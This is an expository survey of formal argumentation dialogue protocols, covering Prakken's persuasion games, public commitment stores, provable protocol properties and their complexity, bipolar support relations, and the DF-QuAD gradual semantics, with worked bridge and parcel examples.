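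Some protocols are flexible in one respect and strict in another. The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe designed a persuasion protocol in which players can give several arguments for the same statement, but each turn must respond to every claim and argument in the other player's previous turn, including unstated premises. Prakken had difficulty reconstructing Paul and Olga's conversation under these rules. When Paul argues that his car is safe because it has an airbag, Olga must either concede or challenge the unstated premise that an airbag makes a car safe. If she concedes both this premise and that the car has an airbag, her commitments imply Paul's claim. If she challenges the premise, Paul has to defend it, and the conversation takes a different course.

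Prakken's liberal protocol, at the other extreme, lets either player speak at any time after the first two moves and reply to any of the other's earlier moves. In the toll example, if P retracts "shortest" and argues from the lack of a toll instead, O can still produce a map to show that the bridge is not the shortest route. After O6 in the bridge dialogue, P could concede that the notice has not expired and then ask how O knows that the city renewed it. Both moves are legal but pointless. A liberal protocol depends on the players cooperating, and Prakken warns that software agents programmed to be self-interested will try every possibility to avoid losing.

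The relevant protocol is a compromise in which the player who is currently losing moves and keeps the turn until it is winning. A turn therefore consists of any number of surrenders followed by at most one attack. P can still go back and mention the toll, but the protocol rules out O's map and P's pointless question.

The drawback of requiring relevance is that a player cannot make two attacks in one turn. If Olga wants to challenge Paul's claim with both the newspaper reports about airbags and the car's high top speed, she must wait for him to answer one objection before she raises the other. Prakken's weaker version of relevance also allows an attack that gives the speaker an additional way to win or removes one of the other player's. Olga can then raise both objections at once, and Paul has to answer both to regain the lead. This suits settings such as parliamentary debate, where speakers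 respond to a whole speech.

None of these protocols prevents a player from asking "why" about every new premise. The relevance test does not help, because asking "why" makes the asker the current winner until the other player answers. If the agents run out of time, the one that attacked last wins, and "why" is the easiest attack to make. Prakken suggests either a set of facts that nobody can challenge or a third party who can reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue against the premise.

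The requirement that every move has a target also excludes some ordinary ways of arguing. Prakken gives the example of a witness who says that the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, and then whether the day was in the summer holiday. The witness says yes to both, and the prosecutor asks whether all students are away then. The first two questions work because they do not reveal their target. Mackenzie's game and the Walton and Krabbe protocol can represent this exchange because their "question" locution has no such restriction, but their dialogues stray from the issue more easily.

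### Why commitments are public and beliefs are not

A commitment store records what an agent has said, which may differ from what it believes. For example, a guilty defendant who pleads innocent is committed to being innocent. Prakken says that a protocol has a public semantics if the set of legal moves never depends on the agents' private beliefs. His own protocols have this property, but the protocol of Amgoud and colleagues does not, because its rationality rules refer to each agent's knowledge base.

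The rules leave out beliefs mainly because nobody else can check what an agent believes. KQML and FIPA, two early standards for messages between software agents, defined messages in terms of the participants' beliefs and intentions. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) recounts the computer scientist Munindar Singh's objection that no third party could verify whether an agent was complying. Suppose a rule allowed O to claim that the city renewed the notice only if O believed it. A referee with a complete transcript could not tell whether O had broken the rule. The referee could, however, use the transcript to check a rule that forbade O to contradict its own commitments.

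Singh instead defined the meaning of a message by the public commitments it creates or changes. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) uses a football match to illustrate the idea that speaking is a kind of action. When the referee says "foul", it is a foul and the state of the game changes, but the same word from a player has no such effect. According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), many modern approaches to agent communication also define meaning by what is publicly observable.

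Rules about belief can distort a dialogue even when every agent obeys them. Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, shows this with a protocol that Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud published in 2003. Each agent has a fixed attitude that determines what it can claim. A confident agent can claim anything for which it has an argument. A careful agent can do so only if it also has no stronger counterargument, and a thoughtful agent needs an argument that is acceptable under grounded semantics. Matching attitudes, called credulous, cautious and sceptical, determine what an agent accepts. When one agent makes a claim, the other must concede it if its attitude allows. Otherwise it must claim the opposite if it can, or ask why if it cannot.

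The agents reason from their own beliefs plus everything in the commitment stores, which can force an agent to accept a claim merely because somebody has made it. In Prakken's example, adapted here to the bridge, P believes that the notice has expired and that, if it has, the bridge is open. O believes that the notice has not expired. When P claims that the bridge is open, the claim enters P's commitment store, so O can use it as a premise and construct the trivial argument "the bridge is open, therefore the bridge is open". O has no argument that the bridge is closed. Its belief about the notice would defeat P's reason, but P has not had to state that reason. O must therefore concede, whatever its attitude, even though their combined beliefs do not support P's claim.

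Prakken suggests that agents could reason only from their own beliefs and commitments, or take into account how reliable each source is. The first of these does not rescue the conversation between Paul and Olga. He tried four combinations of attitudes and information, with all their beliefs equally strong:

| Paul | Olga | Use the other's commitments? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| thoughtful, sceptical | careful, cautious | no | Each makes a claim and the dialogue ends without agreement |
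| thoughtful, sceptical | careful, cautious | yes | Olga concedes at once |
| thoughtful, sceptical | thoughtful, sceptical | yes | Only Paul gives his reasons; no agreement |
| thoughtful, sceptical | careful, sceptical | yes | Only Olga gives her reasons; no agreement |

The two agents never both get to argue their case in these dialogues. This strictness keeps the dialogues short and ensures that they end, and the assumptions about what agents believe allowed Parsons and colleagues to prove several properties of the protocol. Prakken prefers to treat attitudes as part of an agent's design, so that a careful agent is careful by choice and not because the protocol requires it.

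A belief rule does not guarantee honesty either. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can lie if they can construct acceptable arguments for the lies. Prakken's public protocol also allows agents to lie, but its rules do not depend on their honesty. The protocol can still enforce consistency with the record. For example, if O has conceded that there is a closure notice, a rule can prevent O from later asking P to prove that there is one.

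An implementation of a public protocol can still depend on private judgement. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a debating platform for people and language models, built on Prakken's 2006 specification. Debaters write ordinary text, and a model classifies each sentence as a locution and updates the commitment stores. A debate ends when someone concedes or retracts their original claim, or when it reaches a limit on turns or time. But when the debater is a language model, that model decides whether it has made a losing move. Robinson and colleagues point out that some models may admit defeat more readily than others, which would distort the results.

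## What can be proved about a protocol

Once somebody has written down a protocol's locutions, effect rules and turn-taking, it becomes possible to prove things about every dialogue that follows them. Most results concern six properties:

- A protocol terminates if every dialogue under it ends after finitely many moves.
- It is free of deadlock if the agent whose turn it is always has a legal move, unless the dialogue is over.
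- It is successful if every dialogue reaches its goal, which usually means that the agents agree on the topic.
- It is sound if the agents agree only on claims that are acceptable in the joint framework.
- It is complete if they agree on every topic that is acceptable in the joint framework.
- It is order-independent if the agents' starting knowledge fixes the outcome, whatever order they speak in.

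Suppose O keeps quiet about the renewed notice in the parcel dispute. The dialogue terminates, and it succeeds because both agents accept a. The outcome is still unsound, because a is out in the joint framework.

Many agents store premises and build arguments from them only when they need to. P may then hold one premise of an argument and O the other, so neither can build the argument alone. For such agents, the joint framework has to include every argument that can be built from their combined premises.

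### Termination and deadlock

In the protocol that Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons adapted from Mackenzie's DC, an agent can ask about any formula at almost any point. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) point out in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* that two agents could therefore keep asking each other about arbitrary formulas indefinitely. Their own protocols, for information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion, end the dialogue as soon as an agent repeats a move. These dialogues must terminate because each agent has a finite knowledge base and so a finite stock of moves, and once it has used them all it can only repeat itself.

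This argument gives a very loose limit on length, because agents can assert sets of formulas and a knowledge base of n formulas has 2ⁿ subsets. The structure of the dialogues gives a tighter limit. Suppose O asks whether the bridge is open, P says yes, and O challenges this. P replies with the premises of its argument, and O accepts or challenges them one at a time. P's only support for a premise is the premise itself, so P can only restate it. If O still cannot accept it, O's next challenge repeats the last one and the dialogue ends. At worst the premises make up P's whole knowledge base, so the number of moves grows only in proportion to its size.

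A finite knowledge base can still support infinitely many arguments. In classical logic, the single premise x supports arguments for "x", "x and x", "x and x and x" and so on. In *An axiomatic approach for persuasion dialogs*, Amgoud and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2013) note that this is usually the case, and they require both the number of moves and their content to be finite. A proof that counts the available moves has to treat such variants as one argument or restrict claims to a finite list.

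*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of proof for a dialogue between an AI system, the explainer, and a person who wants to understand one of its decisions, the explainee. The explainee can query a statement, and the explainer can support it with an argument. Either can refute the other's arguments or say "understand". Every query must be new, and speakers cannot reuse their own supporting or refuting arguments. Since both knowledge bases are finite, the dialogue must end.

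Their protocol also guards against deadlock. The explainee may say "understand" exactly when it can neither query nor refute, and the explainer exactly when it can neither support nor refute, so an agent with no other move always has this one. Without such a move, an agent could have no legal reply. This would happen if O had to answer every claim by conceding it or asserting the opposite, but had no argument either way and would not accept a claim without one. Parsons and colleagues avoid this by letting an agent answer a question with a symbol that means it cannot say. Their agents can also always answer a challenge, because they may assert only what they have an argument for.

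### How attitudes decide what agents agree on

Exits of this kind let a dialogue end with nothing settled, so termination does not guarantee success. In the information-seeking protocol, agents can fail to agree even when one could convince the other. Suppose P claims that a bridge is open because no closure is in force. O knows of a closure notice and challenges that premise. P knows that the notice has expired, but O never has to state its objection, so P has no occasion to mention the expiry. Parsons and colleagues find this failure acceptable when one agent is only seeking information, but the persuasion protocol has a similar fault. The persuader gets no chance to attack the grounds of the hearer's contrary arguments, so it succeeds only if its premises outrank all of them.

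Otherwise the result depends on the attitudes introduced earlier. A credulous or confident agent needs only an argument for a claim. A cautious or careful agent must also have no stronger argument for the opposite. A sceptical or thoughtful agent needs an argument acceptable under grounded semantics.

Some claims pass the cautious test but fail the sceptical one, and others do the reverse. An argument may beat every direct argument for the opposite conclusion and still rest on a premise that a stronger argument defeats, in which case a cautious agent accepts its conclusion and a sceptical agent does not. Conversely, an argument may face a stronger direct rival that a still stronger argument defeats, and then only the sceptical agent accepts its conclusion.

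As a result, some agents can assert claims they would not accept from another agent. The table shows which combinations of attitudes guarantee that an agent would accept everything it can assert.

| Accepts claims as | Asserts as confident | Asserts as careful | Asserts as thoughtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| credulous | yes | yes | yes |
| cautious | no | yes | no |
| sceptical | no | no | yes |

An agent in one of the "no" cells can mislead another without lying, by convincing it of something the speaker would reject. Credulous agents never do this, but they accept any claim backed by an argument, even when they hold a stronger argument against it. Parsons and colleagues therefore recommend only two designs, cautious with careful and sceptical with thoughtful.

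Each design has a provable guarantee when both agents share it. If both are cautious and careful, an agent can convince the other of p only if it believes p more strongly than either agent believes the opposite. If both are sceptical and thoughtful, an agent can convince the other of p only if p is acceptable to both after the dialogue.

Neither guarantee ensures that the outcome is sound with respect to the agents' pooled premises. Suppose P knows that the bridge has a three-tonne limit and O knows that the van weighs four tonnes, but neither has shared this information. Both can honestly find "send the parcel over the bridge" acceptable, although their combined knowledge defeats it.

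### The cost of finding a legal move

Rules that depend on attitudes require an agent to reason before it speaks. An algorithm can label an existing argument graph in time proportional to its size, but these agents have to construct their arguments from formulas of propositional logic. Parsons and colleagues work out how hard that is.

Their results use some standard classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that makes it easy to check, and in co-NP if every "no" answer does. Σ₂ᵖ is one level up. Its problems ask whether some choice passes a test that is itself a co-NP problem. Π₂ᵖ contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" exchanged. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

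| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does h follow from the knowledge base, contradictions included? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there an argument for h, meaning a minimal consistent set of premises that entails it? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given set of premises for h minimal? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does any argument undercut a given argument, by contradicting one of its premises? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given argument free of such attacks? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

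The second row shows the source of the difficulty. To establish that an argument for h exists, one can guess a set of premises and a truth assignment that makes them all true, which shows that they are consistent. One must then check that h is true under every assignment that makes the premises true, which is a co-NP problem.

To show that the problem is as hard as anything in Σ₂ᵖ, Parsons and colleagues start from a problem known to be that hard, which asks whether some values of the variables x make a formula true whatever the values of the variables y. They build a knowledge base containing "xᵢ is true" and "xᵢ is false" for every xᵢ, and take the formula as h. A consistent subset can include at most one statement from each pair, so choosing premises means choosing values for the x variables. The chosen premises entail h exactly when those values make the formula true for every y.

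Confident and credulous agents only need to find an argument. Careful and cautious agents must also look for stronger arguments on the other side. Thoughtful and sceptical agents have the hardest task because they must show that an argument is acceptable, which includes showing that at least one argument has no undercutter. Parsons and colleagues conclude that a direct implementation would be intractable and suggest less expressive languages. One candidate is Horn clauses, which are if-then rules with a single conclusion and conditions joined only by "and", and which allow proofs in polynomial time.

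### Success as understanding

These are worst cases, and programs can do much better on typical ones. Vasileiou and colleagues ran their explainer protocol on a laptop with knowledge bases of up to 800,000 formulas, and in the slowest setting a whole dialogue of 556 moves took 863 seconds on average. They also proved that every terminated dialogue under their protocol is successful, a theorem that none of the persuasion protocols has.

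The theorem depends on its definition of success. The explainee's knowledge base represents what the explainee thinks the explainer knows, and may be empty. After the dialogue, the explainee adds the premises of the explainer's arguments, starting with the most recent, and deletes as many of its original formulas as consistency requires. It stops when every statement it asked about follows from its knowledge base. The dialogue is successful if some selection of the explainer's arguments makes this possible. The explainer's own knowledge entails all these statements, so it has an argument for each. At worst, the explainee adopts everything the explainer has said.

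This does not depend on the quality of the arguments. In an example from Vasileiou and colleagues, the explainee's last argument attacks a statement f, and the explainer has no reply. The update adds f anyway and deletes the rule the objection relied on. That makes sense if the explainee wants to know how the explainer thinks, and Vasileiou and colleagues stress that the explainee may still disagree, but it would be a bad way to find out whether f is true.

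They measure understanding by how similar the two knowledge bases become. With K for the formulas in a knowledge base, B for the single facts that it entails, E for the explainee and R for the explainer, similarity is

w · 2|K_E ∩ K_R| / (|K_E| + |K_R|) + (1 − w) · 2|B_E ∩ B_R| / (|B_E| + |B_R|),

where w sets the weight of the formulas against the facts. In the example, with w at one half, similarity rises from 0 to 0.90. A single explanation, giving only the premises for the original decision and deleting one conflicting belief, brings it to 0.50.

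The simulations compared the dialogue with single explanations at 16 sizes of knowledge base and four levels of conflict. Vasileiou and colleagues write that the dialogue consistently did better, and it did in 62 of the 64 settings. With the largest knowledge base and the most conflict, similarity rose by 67.6% with the dialogue and 37.8% without it. But the measure favours long exchanges, because it rises with every formula the explainee copies, and a longer dialogue offers more to copy.

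They also tested the idea on people, 97 of whom finished the study. Participants had to find out why a household robot was offline. One group of 49 received a single explanation, while the other 48 could choose from four prepared questions and stop whenever they liked. The group that could ask questions averaged 2.60 out of 4 on a comprehension test, compared with 0.30 for the other group. It also reported higher satisfaction, at 3.57 out of 5 compared with 2.94. Both differences were statistically significant.

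The gap in comprehension is suspiciously large. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would score 1 out of 4. A score of 0.30 suggests that the scenario or the single explanation steered people towards wrong answers. Within the dialogue group, people who asked more than one question scored 3.02, while those who asked only one scored 1.18. Participants chose how many questions to ask, so the more attentive ones may have asked more.

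### Claims that stand on what the agents have said

Agreement can also mean that a claim survives all the arguments in the dialogue. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) gives conditions that guarantee this when arguments are deductions from assumptions. Each assumption has at least one contrary, a statement that conflicts with it. One argument attacks another by deriving a contrary of one of the other's assumptions.

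Each utterance in these dialogues is a pass or contains one claim, rule, assumption or contrary, rather than a whole argument. Every utterance except the claim and passes replies to an earlier one. The parcel dispute could run as follows.

| No. | Speaker | Utterance | Replies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | claim: the parcel should go over the bridge | none |
| 2 | P | rule: it should go over if the bridge is usable | 1 |
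| 3 | P | assumption: the bridge is usable | 2 |
| 4 | O | contrary of "usable": closed | 3 |
| 5 | O | rule: the bridge is closed if the notice is in force | 4 |
| 6 | O | assumption: the notice is in force | 5 |
| 7 | P | contrary of "in force": expired | 6 |
| 8 | P | rule: the notice has expired if nobody renewed it | 7 |
| 9 | P | assumption: nobody renewed it | 8 |
| 10 | O | contrary of "nobody renewed it": renewed | 9 |
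| 11 | O | rule with no conditions: the city renewed it | 10 |

The framework drawn from the dialogue consists of all the rules, assumptions and contraries in the table, and it contains the four familiar arguments. Utterances 2 and 3 give a, 5 and 6 give b, 8 and 9 give c, and 11 gives d. Either agent could have supplied any of these pieces, because "proponent" and "opponent" are sides of the argument here, and an agent can contribute to both.

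Fan and Toni build the protocol from several legal-move functions, each restricting what an agent may say next. An utterance must extend an argument or begin an attack on one, and agents may not make the same reply to an utterance twice. Agents must finish an argument before anyone attacks it. In what they call a focused dialogue, the proponent's side also pursues only one way of supporting the claim and one answer to each attack.

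These rules keep the dialogue in order but cannot make a bad claim good. That takes an outcome function, which checks the finished dialogue. It returns "true" if the following conditions hold:

- Every assumption has a contrary.
- The agents have repeated each piece wherever the rules still allow it, so that no argument is missing.
- The proponent's side has answered every complete argument against it.
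- The proponent's side does not rely on an assumption that it also attacks.

Fan and Toni prove that if a focused dialogue passes these checks, its claim belongs to the grounded extension of the framework drawn from the dialogue. Such a dialogue can be turned into a finite tree containing every attack on the proponent's arguments and an answer to each, much like a winning strategy in the grounded game.

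When A and B attack each other, a dialogue about A can never pass the second check, because the attack can always be repeated one level further down. Fan and Toni add a filter that prevents the same argument from attacking the same assumption twice on the same side. The dialogue can then end, but the theorem guarantees only that the claim is admissible. This matches the difference between the grounded and preferred games.

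The theorems cover only what the agents have said. If O stops after utterance 10, no rule supports "renewed", the dialogue passes every check, and the claim is in the grounded extension of the resulting framework, so the parcel goes to a closed bridge. The theorems hold even if agents withhold what they know, lie or invent rules.

Honest agents can also accept a conclusion on weak grounds. Fan and Toni's main example comes from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, where jurors discuss whether a boy is guilty of murder. Two jurors dismiss the first witness because the second contradicts the first, and then dismiss the second for poor eyesight. The claim that the boy is innocent passes every check, even though the contradiction should count for little if the second witness is unreliable. Nobody states this as a rule, so the framework contains no such attack.

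### Completeness and the order of moves

Fan and Toni leave completeness open, but it can fail in the inquiry protocol of Parsons and colleagues. In that protocol, two agents try to prove something that neither can prove alone, taking turns to add a link to a chain of implications. Suppose P knows that the bridge is closed if a lorry is blocking it, and also that it is closed if the city has renewed the notice. O knows that the city has renewed the notice. Together they can prove that the bridge is closed. If P begins with the rule about the notice, O supplies the missing fact. If P begins with the rule about the lorry, O has nothing to add and the inquiry ends without a proof. The agents know the same things in both cases, so the outcome depends on the order of moves.

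Strict turn-taking causes another failure. If O knows the last two links of a chain, it can add only one before P's turn, and P cannot continue. Parsons and colleagues fix both problems in a second protocol, where agents offer all relevant implications at once and can pass. Even then, agents may miss a proof, because only one agent can speak at a time and its assertions must connect to what somebody has just said. The agent with the crucial link may not get to mention it while the other is pursuing a dead end.

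A protocol that merges inquiry with persuasion can address this by letting agents exchange partial arguments, whose missing premises other agents may supply. In the example, P would offer both implications as incomplete arguments and O would complete the second. *Designing and implementing B2B applications using argumentative agents* (Bentahar, Narendra and colleagues, 2008) presents a protocol for business software in which agents can jointly find arguments for a solution that none of them knew individually. The paper gives termination, soundness and completeness properties for the protocol and illustrates it with a simple online purchasing case.

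In *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge study classes of protocols rather than single ones, building on an earlier finding by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud that outcomes can depend on the order in which agents speak. They prove that in one class, where each agent gets one attempt to persuade the other about the same topic, the two agents cannot both change their minds. For example, once P has persuaded O to use the bridge, O no longer has an acceptable argument against using it, so it cannot argue for its old view.

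In a richer class, agents can dispute the premises of an argument, then the premises of the counterargument, and so on to any depth. Here both agents can change sides. Suppose O opposes the bridge because of the notice, and P convinces it that the notice has expired. O now favours the bridge. Later O mentions that the van weighs four tonnes, without knowing that this matters. P knows about the three-tonne limit and turns against the bridge, so the agents have swapped positions. If the dialogue had stopped just before O mentioned the weight, they would have agreed.

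The example also shows that agreement reached during a dialogue need not last. Parsons and colleagues conclude that results about the richer protocols must cover the whole dialogue, not just its end, and they leave that for later work.

### What full disclosure settles

In all these failures, an agent knew something and did not say it. Suppose instead that the agents have finite knowledge, tell the truth and must eventually state every premise that could bear on the topic. Suppose they also agree on which arguments attack which and use grounded semantics. Whatever order they speak in, they end up with the same premises, and therefore the same arguments and attacks. Because the grounded extension is unique, the outcome is always that of the joint framework. Such a protocol is therefore sound, complete and order-independent.

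Each assumption is needed. If O can invent a renewal, the pool can contain a falsehood. If the agents use preferred semantics, one may adopt {A, C} and the other {B}, even though they share the whole graph. Full disclosure is a demanding requirement outside cooperative settings. Fan and Toni note that Black and Hunter's inquiry system requires agents to disclose all relevant knowledge, whereas Fan and Toni's own dialogues do not.

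In a public debate, designers may not want the outcome to be fixed. Amgoud and Dupin de Saint-Cyr propose requirements for systems in which two agents argue in front of an audience. One is non-determinism, which requires that for every non-trivial claim, some dialogue ends with the claim accepted and another does not, so that the agents' strategies matter. Another is that an agent can sometimes win by withholding an argument. They show that their requirements are incompatible with those that researchers impose on reasoning systems, and suggest that such systems are unsuitable for deciding who has won a debate. For example, reasoning systems need arguments of the form "x, therefore x", because accepting an argument should mean accepting its parts, but such arguments are useless in a debate.

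Amgoud and Dupin de Saint-Cyr also drop the assumption that agents agree on what counts as an attack. Suppose P and O have exchanged only a and b. P recognises an attack only if it contradicts a premise. The premise of a is that the bridge is the shortest route, which b does not contradict, so P keeps a. O also counts arguments with opposite conclusions as attacking each other and ranks a closure notice above distance, so it rejects a. The agents disagree even though they accept the same facts and neither is hiding anything. To determine the outcome, the system has to merge the two attack relations. If it keeps every attack that either agent recognises, b defeats a and O wins. If it keeps only the attacks that both recognise, P wins.

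## Support between arguments and graded strength

In the frameworks used so far, one argument can help another only by attacking its attackers, as c does for a. But people also support claims directly. For example, someone who agrees with P might add that another van crossed the bridge an hour ago. This is a reason to take that route, but it doesn't answer any objection.

In 2005, Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex added a second kind of arrow, for support, to Dung's graph. A bipolar argumentation framework is a triple (AR, attacks, supports), where attacks and supports are both sets of ordered pairs of arguments. According to *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments*, they kept the supporting and supported arguments separate because it seems unnatural to treat one agent's support for another's argument as a rewriting of that argument. The same paper objects that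 an arrow alone does not capture the structure of the arguments in a debate.

### Three readings of a support arrow

Researchers disagree about what a support arrow commits an agent to. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013), in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, give two examples with the same structure that need different treatment. In the first, "the electric meter works" supports "the lamp will light up", and an electrician's report of a failure attacks the claim about the meter. The failure also counts against the claim about the lamp. In the second, "Liverpool wins its last match" supports "Liverpool wins the league", and an injury to Liverpool's best player attacks the claim about the match. The injury does not count against the league title in the same way, because Liverpool also wins the league if Manchester fails to win its last match.

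Suppose x supports y. The literature has three main readings:

- Deductive: an agent that accepts x must accept y. This reading fits the football example and comes from Boella, Gabbay and colleagues, in *Support in abstract argumentation*.
- Necessary: an agent that accepts y must accept x. This fits the lamp.
- Evidential: some arguments, called prima facie arguments, need no support. Any other argument stands only if a chain of supports leads to it from one of these, and without such a chain it cannot attack anything either. This reading comes from Oren and Norman, in *Semantics for Evidence-Based Argumentation*.

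A program can translate deductive or necessary supports into extra attacks and then evaluate the result as an ordinary Dung framework. Al Anaissy, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle-Based Robustness Analysis of Labeling-Based Bipolar Argumentation Semantics*, list four patterns that produce a new attack from x on z:

| Derived attack | Pattern | Reading that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| supported | x supports y, and y attacks z | deductive |
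| mediated | x attacks y, and z supports y | deductive |
| secondary | x attacks y, and y supports z | necessary |
| extended | y supports x, and y attacks z | necessary |

The lamp example requires the secondary attack, but the football example must not include it. Reversing every support arrow turns the deductive reading of support into the necessary one, so a program that handles one can handle both.

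A four-argument graph that Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex use for the necessary and evidential readings of support shows how much the choice of reading matters. In it, r supports s, t supports u, s attacks u, and t attacks r.

| Reading | Derived attacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| supports ignored | none | s, t |
| deductive | r on u, s on t | r, s |
| necessary | t on s, u on r | t, u |
| evidential, with r and t prima facie | none | t, u |
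| evidential, with r, s and t prima facie | none | s, t |

Under the deductive reading, nothing attacks s, so s is in and puts t and u out. Since t was the only attacker of r, r is also in. Under the necessary reading, nothing attacks t, so t is in and puts r and s out, which leaves u without a successful attacker. Under the evidential reading, the result depends on which arguments are prima facie, meaning that they need no support. If r and t are prima facie, t defeats r, so s loses its only support and its attack on u fails. If s is also prima facie, it doesn't need r and defeats u. If only r were prima facie, t could not attack it, and the accepted arguments would be r and s.

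Derived attacks can also combine. Under the deductive reading, accepting r means accepting s and therefore rejecting u, while accepting t means accepting u. So r and t are incompatible, whether or not t attacks r directly. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex add attacks between such arguments because otherwise an agent could accept two arguments whose consequences contradict each other.

They do not recommend one reading over the others, and *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* also finds no absolute way to choose the derived attacks. If two agents share this graph but one reads its supports as deductive and the other as necessary, they will accept opposite pairs of arguments, and neither can learn anything from the other that would end the dispute. A protocol designer therefore has to specify the reading of support along with the evaluation rule.

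The reading of support also affects whether agents' existing conclusions survive a new move. Al Anaissy and colleagues checked when a complete labelling remains valid after one attack or support is added. Under every reading they studied, it remains valid after a new attack on a rejected argument or a new support between two accepted arguments. A new support from an accepted argument to a rejected one leaves it valid under the necessary reading but can invalidate it under the deductive one, which requires anyone who accepts the supporting argument to accept the supported one too.

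### Base scores and the DF-QuAD formulas

Unlike labels, quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks can show that a reason is weak, or that two modest reasons together outweigh a good one. Each argument has a base score, usually between 0 and 1, which is its strength before other arguments are considered. A gradual semantics calculates the argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

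One widely used gradual semantics is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. It replaced an earlier method for scoring design options, QuAD, whose results could jump discontinuously. DF-QuAD first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of an argument's attackers into a single number:

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

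The result is 0 if there are no attackers, and two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75. The same formula combines the supporters. With t for the base score, v⁻ for the combined attackers and v⁺ for the combined supporters, the final strength is

- t − t · (v⁻ − v⁺) if v⁻ ≥ v⁺;
- t + (1 − t) · (v⁺ − v⁻) if v⁺ > v⁻.

So the strength moves from the base score towards 1 if the supporters are stronger, or towards 0 if the attackers are, and the difference between the two sides' combined strengths is the fraction of that distance it moves.

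In the bridge example, a base score of 1 for every argument gives strengths of 1 for d, 0 for c, 1 for b and 0 for a, which match the labels. With base scores of 0.5, d has strength 0.5, c has 0.25, b has 0.375 and a has about 0.31. The accepted arguments still rank above the rejected ones, but b falls below the midpoint because its only attacker, c, still weakens it despite being defeated. In a labelling, a defeated attacker has no effect.

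The calculation starts from arguments with no attackers or supporters, so it needs a graph without cycles. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, extend it to cyclic graphs by treating the formulas as simultaneous equations, with every base score set to 0.5. They sketch a proof that a solution always exists and conjecture that it is unique. In the three-argument example, the equations are A = 0.5 − 0.5B, B = 0.5 − 0.5A and C = 0.5 − 0.5B. The only solution gives all three arguments a strength of one third, so it favours neither {A, C} nor {B}, the two options under the labellings.

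*Argumentation for Common Ground* (Cavatorta and Rago, 2026) compares DF-QuAD with another gradual semantics, QEM, by the properties that each satisfies. Both satisfy balance, monotonicity and duality. Balance means that an argument with stronger attackers than supporters never ends above its base score, and one with stronger supporters never ends below it. Monotonicity means that strengthening an attacker never raises the strength of the argument it attacks. Duality means that if one argument's supporters are another's attackers and the reverse also holds, and their base scores add up to 1, then their final strengths also add up to 1. Only QEM satisfies strict monotonicity, which requires every strengthening of an attacker to change the strength of the argument it attacks. In DF-QuAD, once an argument has an attacker of strength 1, the combined attack is already 1 and further attackers change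 nothing.

Cavatorta and Rago use these frameworks to look for peace agreements that both Israelis and Palestinians might accept. In their hypothetical example, an agreement may contain a halt to settlement building, Palestinian recognition of Israel, both or neither. The Israeli citizen endorses only recognition, and the Palestinian citizen only the halt. For each citizen, a clause supports or attacks an agreement depending on whether the citizen endorses the clause and whether the agreement contains it. Further arguments support or attack the clauses. Both citizens rank the agreement containing both clauses second out of four, because each cares more about getting the clause they want than about avoiding the other. A list of the clauses each citizen endorses would not show this ranking. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) uses the same kind of framework to resolve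 conflicts between the preferences of people who share a robot.

### Argumentative exchanges

These applications gather everyone's reasoning in one place before calculating anything. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, instead let the agents keep their reasoning private and disclose it piece by piece. They intend this for a machine that explains a prediction to a human who may disagree with it, though their definitions allow any number of agents.

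All the agents consider one claim, e. Each has its own method for calculating strengths and a private acyclic graph with base scores, in which every argument leads to e through attacks and supports. An agent's stance on e is positive, neutral or negative, which in the examples means that e's strength is above, at or below 0.5.

The agents also share a public exchange graph, which has attacks and supports but no scores. At the start it contains only e. At each step, agents may add attacks or supports from their private graphs, but they cannot withdraw or repeat a contribution. Every other agent then copies each new relation into its private graph. If the relation includes an argument that the agent did not know, the agent chooses a base score for it. The agent cannot change its old base scores or its method of calculation.

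An exchange begins with a conflict, meaning at least two agents have different stances on e. It is resolved at the first step where all the stances match, and unresolved if the agents give up before then. Agents announce their stances but keep their scores and strengths private.

Unlike the dialogues in Prakken's framework, these exchanges contain no questions, concessions or retractions. An agent gives way by announcing a new stance. That stance depends on the agent's private scores, so nobody else can check it against the record. The reliability of the result therefore depends on the agents' honesty, which Rago and colleagues assume. They also assume that agents that know the same two arguments agree on whether one attacks or supports the other.

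### A worked exchange

In an example from Rago and colleagues, a machine and a human both use DF-QuAD. The letters a to d here do not refer to the arguments in the bridge example. Both agents know that a attacks e and b supports e. Only the machine knows that c supports a, and only the human knows that d attacks a and f supports b.

| Argument | Machine's base score | Machine's strength | Human's base score | Human's strength |
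|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0.7 | 0.336 | 0.6 | 0.712 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | unknown | |
| d | unknown | | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| f | unknown | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

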